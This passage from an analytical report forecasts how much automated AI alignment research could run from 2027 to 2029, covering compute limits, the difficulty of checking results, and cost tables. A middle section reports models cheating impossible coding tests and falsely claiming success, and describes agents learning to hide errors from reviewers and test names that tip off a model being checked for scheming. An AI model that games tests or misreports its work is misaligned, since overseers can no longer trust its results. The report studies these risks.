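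Davidson also argues that the number of experiments matters more than the amount of compute, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A sceptic could reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these need more compute as the largest models grow. Davidson answers that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments over the past decade, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed.

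A commenter on his post objects to the formula because it treats today's mix of labour and compute as balanced. If a single slow researcher had all of today's GPUs, the same calculation with a manufacturing-like value of ρ would imply that even billions of superintelligent assistants could speed up that researcher's work only about fourfold. AI companies already work far more than four times as fast as one slow person would, so the formula's ceiling can't be right for every starting point.

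This objection is a strong reason to doubt any precise ceiling, but it doesn't show that compute is no limit. If compute is the scarcer input today, extra labour could help even less than the table suggests. Davidson gives only a 10% to 40% chance that, despite these limits, better software could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year without more hardware.

A laboratory can't free much compute for experiments by cutting back on its final training runs. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, those runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments, broadly defined, used the other 90%. Moving all of that 10% to experiments would raise the experiment budget by just 11% (own arithmetic). Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents, so outsiders can't tell how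 the companies divide compute between running agents and running experiments.

If labour does replace compute, the number of experiments may fall as research improves. Agents that plan more carefully, stop bad runs early and test ideas on smaller models need fewer full training runs to reach the same answer.

### The limit of checking

Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and checking their agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. This is encouraging for problems with a reliable score. They expect test design to become the main bottleneck.

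*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could lead a company to believe a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents doing the research never try to sabotage the work. The argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge.

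One such task is deciding how much a test reveals about real behaviour. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply. Agents trained for human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so their remaining mistakes are likely to be ones that reviewers miss.

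Some of these mistakes may also be unlike human ones. In an example from the paper, an agent tests whether a model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the name appears in the model's input, it reveals the test's purpose. If a thousand variants were scored with that file, each could look like a separate success.

A second difficult task is combining many results that share the same weaknesses. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong for its own reasons. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. Now suppose all ten conclusions also depend on a shared assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that they all fail if it is. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 5%, and adding a thousand more papers with the same assumption wouldn't bring it below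 that (own arithmetic, on invented figures). Agents that share weights, training data and methods are likely to produce evidence with this weakness.

In most sciences, later work gradually exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues don't think alignment researchers can count on this, because the first clear sign of a mistake might be a dangerous model already in use.

The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and its direct evidence comes from easier cases. For example, when developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks encourage cheating, so these figures don't show how often ordinary research contains hidden errors. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

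Their concern applies much more to what a company concludes from a result than to the result itself, such as whether a method reduces sycophancy on a hidden benchmark. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, which can be scored, would help AI make progress on problems that can't be scored. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that success on scored tasks is enough. To know that the skill carries over, people would have to evaluate the agents on the harder task, which they can't yet do reliably. This disagreement matters more for the value of a million experiments than any of the unit costs do.

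The volume of work makes checking harder. At 15 minutes per short paper, a million variants would keep about 140 people reading full-time for a year (own arithmetic). Reviewers in a hurry are also more likely to miss mistakes. Reading only the winners would take far less time, but reviewers would miss a flaw in the test that chose them.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest one way to reduce the reading. An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies meant to capture its findings. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and the studies would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. Nobody has yet shown that this works. The new studies could also preserve an error found throughout the original research, because the score depends on predicting the original conclusions, whether or not they are true.

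### How much alignment research can be scored automatically

There is no reliable estimate of this share. Wen and colleagues say that most of today's alignment research can't be graded by its outcome, which implies a share below half. Neither they nor Bowkis and colleagues give a figure.

Counts of papers can't show how much safety research can be scored, because a single project usually mixes tasks that can be scored, such as training a model to pass a test, with tasks that can't, such as deciding whether the test measures the right thing. Between a fifth and a half of the safety papers in the LessWrong tally are on topics that often involve training models, and those papers are the most likely to contain experiments with a score. Some interpretability work can also be scored.

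The share also changes as people build better tests. Honesty was hard to score before there were honesty benchmarks, but a poor benchmark can make a problem look solved when it isn't. A useful estimate would require breaking a sample of projects into tasks and asking several experts which tasks have a score they would trust. Until somebody does this, the evidence supports only a rough estimate of "less than half."

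### Forecasts for 2027 to 2029

The low and middle forecasts assume that tests are the main limit:

*method variants = people who build tests × test sets per person × variants per search*

A test set is the group of benchmarks for one failure, and each set supports one search of 166 variants. The high forecast assumes that AI writes enough good tests that money becomes the limit. A3 already writes most of its own tests, but nobody has shown that this works across hundreds of failures.

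| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alignment researchers in 2027 | 880 | 1,800 | Not a limit |
| Share who build tests | 5% | 10% | Not a limit |
| Test sets per builder in 2027 | 4 | 12 | Not a limit |
| Growth after 2027 | 21% more people a year | 21% more people a year, each building twice as many sets as the year before | Budget rises from $780 million to $2.1 billion by 2029 |
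| Share of variants that are distinct | 2% | 10% | 30% |

The low figure of four test sets a year is close to the pace of Chen and colleagues, three authors who prepared ten failures for one project. In the middle case, AI help raises the rate from one set a month in 2027 to nearly one a week in 2029. The high case starts from the high estimate of Anthropic's yearly budget for automated alignment experiments. It assumes that by 2029 Anthropic receives all the computing in its largest contracts and gives the same high share of it to alignment.

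All three cases use the same mix of experiments. Of every 1,000 variants, 900 cost $10, 99 cost $1,000 and one costs $100,000. Each search also retrains its ten best methods with three new seeds, to check that their results weren't due to luck. This adds 18% to the number of training runs and brings the average cost of a variant to about $245.

| Year and case (own arithmetic) | Method variants | Training runs | Distinct experiments | Variants compared with the human total |
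|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, low | 29,000 | 35,000 | 600 | 0.2 times |
| 2027, middle | 360,000 | 430,000 | 36,000 | 2 times |
| 2027, high | 3.2 million | 3.8 million | 960,000 | 19 times |
| 2028, low | 35,000 | 42,000 | 700 | 0.2 times |
| 2028, middle | 870,000 | 1 million | 87,000 | 5 times |
| 2028, high | 5.3 million | 6.3 million | 1.6 million | 31 times |
| 2029, low | 43,000 | 51,000 | 900 | 0.3 times |
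| 2029, middle | 2.1 million | 2.5 million | 210,000 | 12 times |
| 2029, high | 8.6 million | 10 million | 2.6 million | 50 times |

The last column uses the middle estimate of 170,000 variants a year for human researchers in 2026, but the actual total could be anywhere between 15,000 and 250,000. Across that range, the middle forecast for 2027 would be between 1.4 and 24 times the human total.

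The low case is more useful as a floor than as a prediction. A single team of five agents could run all 29,000 variants in a year. Chen and colleagues probably tried 11,000 to 12,000 in their whole study, including comparison runs and side tests, so three studies of that size would exceed the low case. The total would stay that low only if automated research paused for a long time or researchers generally lost interest in this kind of search. The number of test sets that people build affects this case most, since doubling it doubles every total.

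The middle forecast depends most on the assumption that the number of tests each person builds doubles every year. Without that growth, the 2029 forecast falls from 2.1 million variants to about 530,000. Money is less of a constraint. The experiments would cost about $89 million in 2027 and $520 million in 2029. Anthropic's budget had a middle estimate of $156 million for 2026 and could reach about $410 million, so two or three large companies could together pay for the whole forecast.

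The high case depends most on the share of alignment compute that goes to automated experiments. If that share were 5% instead of 50%, the forecast for 2027 would fall from 3.2 million variants to 320,000, slightly below the middle case. The number of expensive experiments matters almost as much. The one variant in 1,000 that costs $100,000 accounts for nearly half of the spending, and if ten in 1,000 cost that much, the same budget would pay for only about 600,000 variants. A laboratory that checks more of its results by repeating them on commercial-scale models would therefore report a much lower total.

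The counts of distinct experiments are the least certain. The 2% in the low case includes only different families of methods, while the 10% and 30% are assumptions. Even 10% may be too high when thousands of searches run at once, because searches on related failures will often arrive at the same method. The available evidence covers only repetition within a single search.

In the middle case, the number of variants grows almost sixfold between 2027 and 2029. If labour and compute also grew at that rate, research output would grow by a factor of only 2.4 to 3.2 under the AI Futures equation (own arithmetic).
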